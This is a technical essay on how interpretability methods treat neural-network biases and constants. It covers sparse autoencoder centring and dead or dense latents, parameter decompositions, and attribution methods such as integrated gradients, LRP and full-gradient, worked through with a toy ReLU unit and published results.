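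Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, one per coordinate. In the example, γ is 4.12/1.41, or about 2.9. For random encoder weights in many dimensions, they derive the share of latents that no input can turn on:

Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value, and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. The share is negligible at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches one half as γ grows. TopK makes things worse, since the k latents best aligned with the mean can win on every input. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, up to 99.2% could be dead at the start. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for latents that were never positive and 0.89 for those that never reached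 the top k.

In principle, the SAE's bias could learn the mean during training, but it does so slowly. A change in a latent's weights is multiplied by the activation, so a small change can reconstruct a large mean, whereas the bias itself has to move all the way to the mean. Once some latents reconstruct the mean, little error remains to push the bias towards it. In synthetic data with γ = 20, a bias trained alone reached about 99% of the mean within 120,000 steps, but a bias trained together with the latents had reached only 87% after a million. In three real models, including the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, the bias had learned less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps.

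Starting the bias at the centre avoided this. In a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents, and almost none with centring. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one four times as large.

Centring helped much less with language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, and centring changed little in GPT-2 and Pythia. Centring also wasn't enough for Evo1, a genomic model in which four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Even after centring, 73% of the latents in Evo1's SAE were dead at the start, because only latents aligned with the few dominant components could reach the top k.

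The choice of centre matters when a few tokens have extreme activations, as the first token often does in language models. In four of the 19 models tested, such tokens pulled the mean far from the typical activation. The geometric median is much less sensitive to them:

| Model | Dead at the start, no centring | Centred on the mean | Centred on the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (images) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
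| DINOv3-7B (images) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (text) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (text) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four cases, subtracting the mean was worse than subtracting nothing. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median as a robust starting point for TopK SAEs, while Dorrell concludes that it is the best final bias under an L1 penalty. These independent arguments make the geometric median a more attractive default than the mean.

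This experiment compares starting values and doesn't test tied biases against separate ones. The equations suggest that starting values matter even more when the biases are separate. As a tied b moves towards the mean during training, it shifts every latent's weighted sum, which can revive a dead latent. When Simon and colleagues froze the tied bias, latents that were negative on all inputs stayed dead throughout training. A separate decoder bias never enters the encoder, so training it cannot revive a dead latent. Another remedy, used in Anthropic's 2025 set-up, is a small penalty that pushes inactive latents towards firing.

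### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts a layer's output y from its input x, usually for an MLP. Its best decoder bias is ȳ − Dz̄, the mean output minus the latents' average contribution. The mean input no longer appears in the formula, though it still affects which latents fire at the start of training.

Tying the biases makes little sense for a transcoder. Its input and output have different means and may have different numbers of coordinates, so one vector cannot centre both. Anthropic's 2025 equations cover the case where the target differs from the input, with an encoder bias chosen from firing rates and a decoder bias that starts at zero. An analyst who prefers centring would need to compute separate centres for the inputs and outputs. Simon and colleagues suggest that centring may help transcoders by preventing dead latents, but their experiments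 are on SAEs.

A transcoder's decoder bias is also not the bias of the layer it imitates. The example unit computes ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 4), with an average output of 5. A transcoder with one latent that copies the unit has a decoder bias of 5 − 5 = 0. Another has latents x1 − 3 and x2, which both average 1, and decoder weights 2 and 1, so its decoder bias is 5 − (2·1 + 1·1) = 2. Both predict all four outputs exactly, but neither has the unit's bias of −4 as its decoder bias. In an MLP with an output bias b2, the transcoder's b contains b2 plus any constant part of the neurons' contribution that the latents leave out. Reading b as "what the layer adds regardless of input" is therefore safe only for the training data.

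### Dense latents

Some latents fire on a large share of tokens despite the sparsity constraint. Researchers have disagreed about whether these *dense latents* are training artifacts or real features. They could also be constants that belong in the bias.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates dense latents. They took an SAE for layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B and removed from the activations the space spanned by latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. When they removed the space spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

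The dense latents therefore come from something in the activations. But setting a subspace to zero removes both the mean activation within it and the variation around that mean, so this test doesn't show which of the two the latents were reconstructing. Retraining after subtracting only the mean within that subspace would distinguish the two possibilities.

The geometry of the latents is better evidence that they represent variation rather than a constant. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder weights. Each pair represents one line through activation space, with one latent for each side of the bias. A constant would need only one latent, which would fire on every token.

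Dorrell proves that such pairs encode a dense quantity with the lowest L1 penalty when latents must be non-negative. If the quantity sits at its lowest value on more than half the data, one latent is enough. Otherwise the best solution has two opposite latents, one firing above the median and the other below it, so neither fires more than half the time. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found the pairs in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and Dorrell notes that they disappear when latents may be negative. Moving the bias along the line changes how often each latent fires, but it can't replace the pair.

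Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted many of the dense latents into six types. The last column follows from the algebra of the bias and has not been the subject of an experiment:

| Type | What the latents track | Could a better bias replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Partly, with a separate bias for each position |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | No |
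| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the scores of next words | Some, if only their average matters |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | No |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | No |
| Principal-component | The first principal component of the activations | Only if that component is mostly the mean |

A position-specific bias could account only for the latents that track distance from the start of the text, not from the start of a sentence or paragraph, because sentences and paragraphs start at different positions in different texts.

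Context-binding latents are dense latents that can be informative without having a fixed meaning. In one experiment, researchers strengthened one latent of a pair while the model continued a text, then asked a language model judge which of the two latents the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when it saw examples of the latents firing in the same text, but 53 to 80% unclear when the examples came from other texts.

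One experiment comes close to testing whether a bias could replace nullspace latents. The researchers fixed the activation's value along a latent's direction at the value given by the decoder bias, which removed the variation. For one latent, this substantially lowered the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions. The effect shrank when the researchers also fixed the scale of the final normalisation, so the model apparently uses this direction to control its confidence through that scale, which a constant cannot do. Holding other nullspace latents constant had a negligible effect on entropy, so a bias might serve just as well for them, at least by this measure.

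At layer 25, nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents another 20%. Over the whole model, however, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

A better bias could remove dense latents in some cases. Suppose activations have the value 10 along a direction on 70% of tokens and 0 on the rest. With a bias of 0, a latent for that direction fires on 70% of tokens, but with a bias of 10 along it, a latent pointing the opposite way fires on only 30%. In another case, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with badly placed biases, and some latents fired on every input because they were reconstructing the mean that the bias had not yet learned.

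Whether a latent is dense also depends on the dataset. When Dorrell applied an SAE trained on English web text to other texts, a latent that fired on occasional French loan words in English fired widely on French Wikipedia. An SAE trained on French would probably put much of that signal in its bias. Before interpreting a dense latent, it is therefore worth checking how much its activation strength varies and whether the data resemble the SAE's training data.

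### Explained variance and loss recovered

The treatment of the constant also affects the scores by which researchers judge an SAE. *Explained variance* is the R² of a reconstruction, so it too depends on whether the total variation is measured from zero or from the mean. In the example, these totals are 19 and 2:

| Reconstruction | Average squared error | Score measured from zero | Score measured from the mean |
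|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 1), the mean | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| x1 exact, x2 at its mean | 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Always (3, 0), the bias of an exact SAE | 4 | 79% | −100% |
| Exact | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The third row shows that a decoder bias alone can do worse than the mean, even in a perfect SAE. Switching off all latents is therefore a different baseline from predicting the mean.

Centring the data beforehand makes the two totals nearly equal, which removes most of the ambiguity. They can still differ slightly if the test and training data have different means. Sharma reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on centred test activations. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues report 0.994, measured from the mean of their validation data.

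*Loss recovered* measures the effect on the model's behaviour instead. The researcher runs the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and compares the damage with that caused by a baseline replacement:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with SAE) / (baseline loss − original loss).

The baseline may replace the input with zero or with its mean. The same SAE scores higher against a more damaging baseline. The example unit can stand in for the rest of a model, with the average absolute change in its output as the loss. Replacing the input with zero changes the output by 5 on average, replacing it with the mean changes it by 2, and using the reconstruction with x1 exact and x2 at its mean changes it by 1. This reconstruction recovers 80% of the loss with the zero baseline but 50% with the mean baseline. Always predicting the mean recovers 60% with the zero baseline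 and 0% with the mean baseline.

The gap can be much wider in language models, since setting LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero breaks the model but setting them to their mean values does not. If a baseline breaks the model, nearly any SAE will recover nearly all of the loss.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used the mean activation as their baseline. Their model estimates the direction a neutrino came from. Replacing its activation with the mean changed the estimate by 56 degrees on average, while using the SAE's reconstruction changed it by 0.65 degrees, which gives a score of about 99%. They report the angles as well as the score, so readers can see how demanding the baseline was.

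## Weight decompositions with the bias as an extra column

A sparse autoencoder keeps its constant in a bias vector, outside its list of features. Methods that decompose a network's weights could instead treat the bias as one more column of the weight matrix. Researchers developing these methods considered this, but each time they ended up treating the constant separately.

### The Local Interaction Basis

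The Local Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2024, is a change of coordinates for each layer. It aims to find features that matter to the next layer and have few connections to that layer's features. The method first appends a coordinate fixed at 1 to each activation, then applies two transformations:

1. It centres the activations, rotates them onto their principal components, drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to a variance of 1.
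2. It computes how sensitive the next layer's features are to each direction, rotates the axes to line up with the directions that matter most, and drops those that have no effect.

The appended 1 allows centring to be written as a single matrix, as described earlier, but the constant itself must be exempt. Its mean is 1, so subtracting the mean from every coordinate, as the published formula does if taken literally, would turn it into 0 and delete the next layer's biases. The constant also has no variance, so the first transformation would drop it. Bushnaq and colleagues leave it out of both rotations in their published pseudocode to keep it "isolated and unchanged".

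In centred coordinates, the example unit ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 4) computes 2·u1 + u2 + 5 on all four inputs, so its gradient with respect to (u1, u2, 1) is always (2, 1, 5). If only this unit mattered and the second rotation included the constant, the first new axis would point along (2, 1, 5) and mix the constant with the content. Because the rotation excludes the constant, the first axis points along (2, 1) instead. The unit's output does not change along (1, −2), so the method drops that direction.

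Bushnaq and colleagues centre the activations but not the gradients, which is the right choice. The example's gradient is the same on every input, so subtracting its mean would give zero, as if the unit ignored its inputs.

A method that holds the constant fixed and rotates only the other coordinates treats the constant as unlike the other features. The extra column makes the equations shorter, but the result is the same as centring the activations and keeping a separate bias vector.

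In small image classifiers, the method always needed fewer connections than principal components to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy, and it isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. In GPT-2 Small and a much smaller language model, it gave sparser connections in some layers, but its features were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, which no rotation can separate. They did not compare different treatments of the bias, so we can't tell from their results whether their choice contributed to the failure in language models.

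### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, and the network should need only a few of them for any given input. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each weight matrix as a sum of *subcomponents*. Each subcomponent is a matrix UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors, and its output is U scaled by the dot product of V and the input x. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

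For each input, a small trained network predicts the *causal importance* of every subcomponent, a number between 0 and 1. The training procedure then multiplies each subcomponent by a random factor between its causal importance and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from none to full. Training pursues three aims:

- The subcomponents must add up to the original weights.
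- The network with randomly weakened subcomponents must give the same output as the original.
- The causal importances should be as small as possible.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey note that their method could decompose biases like any other weights if they were treated as an extra column of the weight matrix. For simplicity, they instead treat the biases as one component that is active on every input, and leave decomposing them to future work. The penalty on causal importance covers only the subcomponents of weight matrices, so, as in a sparse autoencoder, a constant stored in a bias is not penalized.

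### GPT-2's biases

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed GPT-2 Small, a real language model with biases in every layer. They used two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf, and found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size. Their equations mask only weight matrices, and they don't say how they handled the biases. Presumably the biases stayed whole and always active, as in the original method.

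If so, the 96 subcomponents are not the whole mechanism. Christensen and Smith warn that an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends, spreading its attention evenly over the tokens. This remains true with biases, because every query then equals the query bias and every key equals the key bias, so all tokens get the same score. But if only the query subcomponents are inactive, the query bias still multiplies the keys, so the head can attend more to some tokens than others. GPT-2's strong attention to the first token depends partly on this bias, and a count of active subcomponents would miss that contribution.

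Such a small dataset also makes it hard to tell constants apart. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) explains that two subcomponents from different mechanisms can merge into one if they are always active together and V·x is constant for both. On that data, each adds a fixed vector, as a bias would, so one subcomponent can add the sum of both. Decomposing one four-layer transformer on narrow data gave 77 subcomponents, while a decomposition on the full data used at least 1,708 on the same inputs. Merging is one of several possible reasons for such differences.

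### Subcomponents that are almost always needed

Bushnaq, Braun, Clive-Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition, was developed at the interpretability company Goodfire. It weakens the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random and also searches for the combination of weakenings that does the most damage.

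*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does not state whether its model has biases. The model probably has none, since it uses RMSNorm and the paper's attention equations contain no bias terms. Either way, the paper lists only weight matrices, six in each layer, among the parts it decomposes.

Some weight subcomponents still act much like constants. About 205 of the model's roughly 10,000 working subcomponents are causally important on an average token, and a few are important on nearly every token. In the second layer, one query subcomponent is causally important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they make several heads attend to the most recent tokens. Because the model uses rotary position embeddings, if both had exactly constant strength, they would add an amount to each attention score that depends only on the distance between the tokens, just as a query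 bias and a key bias would.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent that is causally important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, line breaks and common connecting words. This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text. A query bias can also produce this kind of fixed preference for certain tokens, so the model seems to have learned weights that substitute for one.

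The researchers call one of the last layer's attention-output subcomponents a "bias". They studied how the model closes an angle bracket, which it does with probability 0.547 on their test prompt. Removing the layer's other attention-output subcomponents from their circuit lowered the probability only to 0.498, while removing the "bias" essentially destroyed the prediction. They think the "bias" matters because it sets the typical size of the activations, not because it computes anything sophisticated. This is plausible in a model with RMSNorm, since removing a large constant vector changes the number that the next normalisation divides everything else by.

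The strength of a subcomponent that is needed on nearly every token may still vary widely and carry information, as the strengths of many dense latents do. A direct test of whether the subcomponent is constant would be to fix V·x at its average and check whether the output changes.

This method reverses how the original one penalizes a constant. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds a term that penalizes each use of a subcomponent more heavily the more often the model needs it, in order to break up subcomponents that serve several unrelated mechanisms. With the published settings and a batch of 32,768 tokens, the penalty per use is about 8.5 units for a subcomponent that is always needed, compared with 5.2 for one needed on 1% of tokens. A constant therefore incurs no penalty if it is in an undecomposed bias, but is among the most heavily penalized things to represent if it is in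 the weights. Two models that compute the same function could get different decompositions for this reason alone.

How an always-on component is counted will matter more if decompositions of larger models allow fewer active components. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trains parameter decompositions of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B with an average of 32 active components. One always-on component would be about 3% of that average.

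### Which part owns the threshold?

Suppose an analyst splits the example unit into a part that takes x1 as input and a part that takes x2, then removes the x1 part on the input (5, 2), where the unit normally outputs 8. If the analyst keeps the bias of −4 as a separate component, the weighted sum is 2 − 4 = −2 and the output is 0. If the analyst treats the bias as the x1 part's threshold and removes it too, the output is 2. The treatment of the bias therefore changes whether the unit seems able to respond to x2 alone.

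Both divisions add up to the same weights and bias, as do many others:

| Part that reads x1 | Part that reads x2 | Shared constant | Output on (5, 2) without the x1 part | Average parts needed, constant counted | Average parts needed, constant free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | x2 | −4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2·x1 − 4 | x2 | none | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2·x1 − 6 | x2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2·x1 − 8 | x2 − 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

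The last two columns give the average number of nonzero parts on the four inputs. If the shared constant counts as a part, the sparsest of these divisions gives the whole bias to x1. If it doesn't count, the sparsest division makes each part zero at its input's lowest value, 3 for x1 and 0 for x2, and leaves a shared constant of 2. Combining both weights and the bias would require only one part in either case, but it would not separate x1 from x2. How the threshold is assigned therefore depends on whether the sparsity rule counts the shared constant, even though thresholds are not part of either version of the rule.

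Giving a part some of the bias amounts to choosing a baseline for it. Removing 2·x1 has the same effect as setting x1 to 0, removing 2·x1 − 4 is like setting it to 2, and removing 2·x1 − 8 is like setting it to its mean, 4. Removing a subcomponent UVᵀ always has the same effect as setting V·x to zero for that subcomponent. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore still has a baseline, the origin of the coordinates in which the network happens to store its weights, although the paper says that working on parameters avoids the need to choose a baseline in activation space.

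A strong argument for a single shared bias component is that thresholds often matter when a feature is absent. On the input (0, 2), the weighted sum including the bias is −2, so the unit stays off, but without the bias it would output 2. With a shared bias, the x1 part contributes nothing on this input and is correctly treated as unimportant. If the x1 part included the bias, it would contribute −4, and the network would need it to keep the unit off because x1 is absent. Most features that interpretability researchers look for are absent on most inputs, so assigning thresholds to them would make many parts active when they should be inactive.

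The argument is weaker for x1 in the original dataset, where x1 is always 3 or 5. A shared bias makes the part 2·x1 necessary on every input, even though only the difference between 3 and 5 is informative. It also makes the removal test equivalent to setting x1 to 0, a value that never occurs. Activations with a large mean have the same problem, because any subcomponent whose V points partly along the mean is likely to be active on most inputs.

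Sharing also makes the bias component hard to interpret. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units, so its first bias vector contains 3,072 thresholds, and there is no reason to expect them to serve the same purpose. If the vector is treated as a single component, every explanation includes all of them. Splitting the vector by unit would make the component smaller, but a unit's threshold can still serve several mechanisms that use that unit. In the example, the −4 applies to the sum of 2·x1 and x2, and the network's parameters don't assign it to either term.

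A compromise would be to let each subcomponent learn its own offset and leave the rest of the bias in one shared term that isn't penalized. The extra column allows this because a subcomponent of the enlarged matrix computes U(V·x + v0), where v0 is its weight on the appended 1. Sparse features could keep an offset of zero, while features like x1 could have a nonzero one. In a model without biases, V can get a similar offset from a constant direction in the activations. The compromise would still need a rule for choosing offsets. Choosing them for sparsity would make x1 = 3 count as "off" simply because it is the lowest value in the data, as the third row of the table shows. That could be wrong for a feature that really is always present. An analyst can check how much the results depend on this choice by removing a subcomponent twice, once with its share of the threshold and once without.

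## Attribution: which input gets the bias's share

The example unit ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 4) outputs 8 on the input (5, 2). An analyst dividing this 8 between x1 and x2 has to decide what to do with the −4. Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers, where an attribution gives each pixel a share of the score for a class. Similar attribution formulas now connect features inside language models.

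### Three methods and the completeness rule

*Gradient times input* multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. At (5, 2) the slopes are 2 and 1, so the shares are 10 and 2.

*Integrated gradients* compares the input x with a baseline x0. It averages the slope along the straight line from x0 to x, then multiplies by the distance:

share of input i = (xi − x0i) · (average slope for input i along the line).

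*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards through the layers. In the version that Kindermans and colleagues tested, input i of a unit with output y receives

(wi·xi / w·x) · y.

The denominator leaves out the bias, so the bias is divided among the inputs in proportion to their weighted values. In the example, the inputs get 10/12 and 2/12 of the output, or 6.67 and 1.33.

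*Completeness* is the rule that the shares must add up to the change in output from the baseline x0, f(x) − f(x0). Integrated gradients satisfies it because adding up the slopes along the line from x0 to x gives the total change. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, prefers a stricter version without a baseline, in which the shares add up to f(x) itself. Gradient times input does not satisfy this version when the biases contribute to the output.

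| Method, for the input (5, 2) | x1 | x2 | Constant | What the shares add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 10 | 2 | −4 left over | 12, or 8 with the bias |
| LRP | 6.67 | 1.33 | none | 8, the output |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 6.67 | 1.33 | none | 8, the rise from 0 |
| Integrated gradients from the mean, (4, 1) | 2 | 1 | none | 3, the rise from 5 |
| Integrated gradients with the constant also starting at 0 | 10 | 2 | −4 | 8, the rise from 0 |

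Gradient times input uses the local formula, 2·x1 + x2 − 4, even at (0, 0), where it gives −4. Its shares therefore add up to 12, the formula's rise from −4 to 8. The unit actually outputs 0 at (0, 0), so its output rises by only 8.

Integrated gradients averages the unit's slopes along the line from zero to the input. A fraction t of the way along, the weighted sum plus the bias is 12t − 4, so the unit is off for the first third of the line. The average slopes are therefore two thirds of 2 and 1, which lowers both shares by a third. The result matches LRP's because the bias is negative. If the bias were +4, the unit would output 4 at zero and 16 at (5, 2). Integrated gradients would then give the inputs 10 and 2, leaving the initial 4 unattributed, while LRP would divide all 16 into 13.33 and 2.67.

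The unit is on everywhere between the mean and (5, 2). Each input is 1 above its mean, so each input's share equals its slope, and the bias affects neither share.

In the last row, the appended 1 grows from zero together with the real inputs. The weighted sum is 12t − 4t = 8t, which is positive from the start, so the slopes are 2, 1 and −4 along the whole line. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the connections in the Local Interaction Basis this way, with integrated gradients from zero and the biases folded into the weights. For ReLU they could skip the averaging, because the slope at the end of the line is also the average slope. They used the same shortcut as an approximation for GELU.

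These shares still depend on the origin: in centred coordinates they are 2, 1 and 5.

### The input-shift experiment

Kindermans and colleagues compared two digit classifiers, one for pixels from 0 to 1 and one for pixels from −1 to 0. Each had three layers of 1,024 units and an accuracy of 98.3%. Because the second network's biases compensate exactly for the shift in pixel values, the researchers argue that an attribution method should produce the same map for both networks. They call this requirement *input invariance*.

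Plain gradients passed, as did GuidedBackprop and PatternNet, two methods for finding the input pattern a network responds to. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros failed. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline passed, as did PatternAttribution.

The example unit shows the same split. Its second encoding here measures inputs from the mean and changes the bias from −4 to 5:

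| Method, for the input (5, 2) | Original inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 10 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| LRP | 6.67 and 1.33 | 5.33 and 2.67 |
| Integrated gradients from a vector of zeros | 6.67 and 1.33 | 2 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients from the dataset mean | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| PatternAttribution | 6.4 and 1.6 | 6.4 and 1.6 |

LRP can assign badly wrong shares after the shift. The input (3, 2) becomes (−1, 1), whose weighted sum without the bias is −1. LRP divides the output of 4 into shares of 8 for x1 and −4 for x2, so x1 gets a large positive share even though its below-average value lowers the output.

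The black-image baseline passed because it shifts with the data. Kindermans and colleagues filled the image with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which is 0 for the first network and −1 for the second, so the difference between each digit and its baseline is the same in both networks.

This works only if every pixel shifts by the same amount. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead, the uniform baseline could not match it, and the checkerboard appeared in the attribution maps. In the example, the lowest value in the dataset is 0, so the baseline is (0, 0). Adding (1, 1) to every input raises the baseline to (1, 1), and the shares stay the same. Adding (1, 0) leaves the lowest value at 0, because x2 is still sometimes 0. The baseline therefore stays at (0, 0), which corresponds to (−1, 0) in the original coordinates, and the shares for (5, 2) change from 6.67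 and 1.33 to 6.86 and 1.14. A baseline computed separately for each pixel, such as the dataset mean, would have shifted with the inputs in both cases.

Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift to produce a chosen explanation. They picked the map they wanted for one digit, a hand-drawn cat, divided it by the gradient and subtracted the digit. Adding the result to the digit makes gradient times input return the chosen map. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and both versions of integrated gradients, although the network classified digits exactly as before. The same method can give x1 no credit in the example. Shifting the inputs by (−5, 5) and changing the bias to 1 turns (5, 2) into (0, 7), with shares of 0 and 7.

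PatternAttribution passed all these tests because it divides a unit's value according to how each input varies with the output, and adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. But an attribution can pass the shift test and still be uninformative. For a single unit, PatternAttribution's proportions are the same on every input that switches the unit on. In the example, x1 always gets 80%, so on (3, 0) PatternAttribution gives x2 a share of 0.4, although x2 is zero, its lowest value in the dataset.

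### The baseline as part of the question

One can argue that integrated gradients gives different maps in these cases because the comparison has changed, not because the method has failed. A baseline of zeros is a black image when pixels run from 0 to 1, but a white image when they run from −1 to 0. The maps ought to differ, since they show which pixels account for the difference in score between the digit and two different images. An analyst who wants to compare the digit with a black image in both cases should use a baseline of −1 in the second network, and the maps will then agree.

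I find no good answer to this reply where the analyst can say what the baseline means.

This fix does not work for gradient times input, which has no stated baseline, and it requires a baseline that has a meaning outside the encoding. Kindermans and colleagues warn that this is harder to check for audio and language models, where people cannot look at an attribution map and recognize an object. A vector of zeros in the middle of a language model may not correspond to any text.

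The right baseline also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Integrated gradients from the mean explains why the example unit outputs 8 rather than its average of 5. It can't explain why the unit is on, because the unit is already on at the mean. To explain that, the analyst needs a baseline where the unit is off, such as (0, 0), and the bias then affects the shares.

### Giving the bias its own share

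Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, trace the problem to attribution maps having too few numbers. For example, a linear formula with two inputs has three parameters (two weights and a bias), but its attribution map has only two entries. They prove that, in general, no map with one number per input can be complete and also satisfy *weak dependence*, which means that the map depends only on the local linear formula.

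Integrated gradients does not satisfy weak dependence. In the example, raising x2 from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the output whether x1 is 3 or 5. But with a baseline of zero, x2 gets a share of 1 at (3, 2) and 1.33 at (5, 2), because a larger fraction of the line from the baseline to (3, 2) lies below the threshold.

Srinivas and Fleuret prefer crediting the biases to choosing a baseline. Their *full-gradient* decomposition splits the output into an input part and a bias part, as Etmann and colleagues do, and gives each input and each bias a separate share. For the example unit, the shares are 10, 2 and −4. The idea had precedents. A NeurIPS (2019) reviewer of their paper noted that LRP was already known to reduce to gradient times input in ReLU networks when the biases receive shares.

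Attribution methods can disagree about the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x nothing. Integrated gradients from zero gives x the whole output of 1, while the full gradient gives it all to the first constant in the formula. Giving x all of the output or none of it is defensible, because moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output but small changes around 2 have no effect.

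In the decomposition, Srinivas and Fleuret also count as biases the running averages that batch normalisation subtracts, and report that these are often much larger than the explicit biases. For a smooth activation function, they add an "implicit bias", which is the function's output minus its slope times the input. At an input of 2, GELU's output is about 1.95 and its slope times the input is about 2.17, so the implicit bias is about −0.22. This value changes with the input, so unlike a learned bias, it is not constant.

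In an image classifier, each bias acts at many places in the image, so its shares form a map. FullGrad adds these maps to the gradient-times-input map. Before adding, it takes absolute values, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image, so the values in the final map no longer sum to the output. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* points out that the practical version also drops the biases of fully connected layers. Grabska-Barwińska objects that the rescaling gives too much weight to later layers, which have many low-resolution maps.

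She also shows that the output can be completely decomposed at any layer into the layer's activations times their gradients, plus the shares of all later biases. The biases' total share therefore depends on which layer the analyst chooses. *LibraGrad* (2024) describes a variant, FullGrad+, that adds the maps from every layer to the bias maps. Each layer's map already contains the contributions of earlier layers, so the sum counts those contributions more than once. It is therefore not a decomposition of the output, though it may still make a useful picture.

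Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, attribute the biases to the inputs instead. Their algorithm works backwards from the output, dividing each layer's bias among the nodes that feed it and combining the result with the previous layer's bias. Together with the gradient, the resulting attributions recover the full local formula.

Any such method needs a rule for dividing the −4, because nothing in the formula 2·x1 + x2 − 4 ties it to either input. Dividing it equally gives final shares of 8 for x1 and 0 for x2. Dividing it in proportion to the weights gives 7.33 and 0.67, and dividing it in proportion to the weighted inputs gives 6.67 and 1.33. All three results satisfy completeness, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

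### How much of a prediction the bias part carries

If the bias part were small, these differences would hardly matter. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, measured it in image classifiers. For each image, they kept the pattern of active units fixed and wrote the network's output as Wx + b, where b collects the contributions of all the biases. They then classified the images using only one of the two parts:

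| Network and images | Both parts | Wx alone | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300, handwritten digits | 98.2% | 97.9% | 18.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.2% | 18.2% | 87.6% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 79.1% | 15.8% | 63.3% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.7% | 5.6% | 58.9% |

An analyst can ignore the bias part on digits, but on the harder tasks a map based only on Wx leaves out most of what determines the answer.

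The results in the last column are possible because b depends on the image. The bias parameters are constant, but the pattern of active units changes with the image and determines how each parameter contributes to the output. A fixed b would give every image the same class and be right on about 10% of CIFAR-10. In *SpecXAI*, Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) found something similar in networks that compress and rebuild shapes. In a network trained on rotated squares, the bias terms produced most of each square, and the other part of the output only corrected the edges.

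Li and colleagues trace the bias part to batch normalisation, because the convolution layers in these networks have no biases. Much of it may therefore come from subtracting running means, in which case its size would depend partly on the choice of origin.

Grabska-Barwińska's results also point to batch normalisation. She set all the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers, which ruined the performance of most of the modern ones. Six older networks without batch normalisation still worked, and only one of them lost more than 1% of its performance. Her test differs from Li and colleagues' because removing the biases also changes which units are active.

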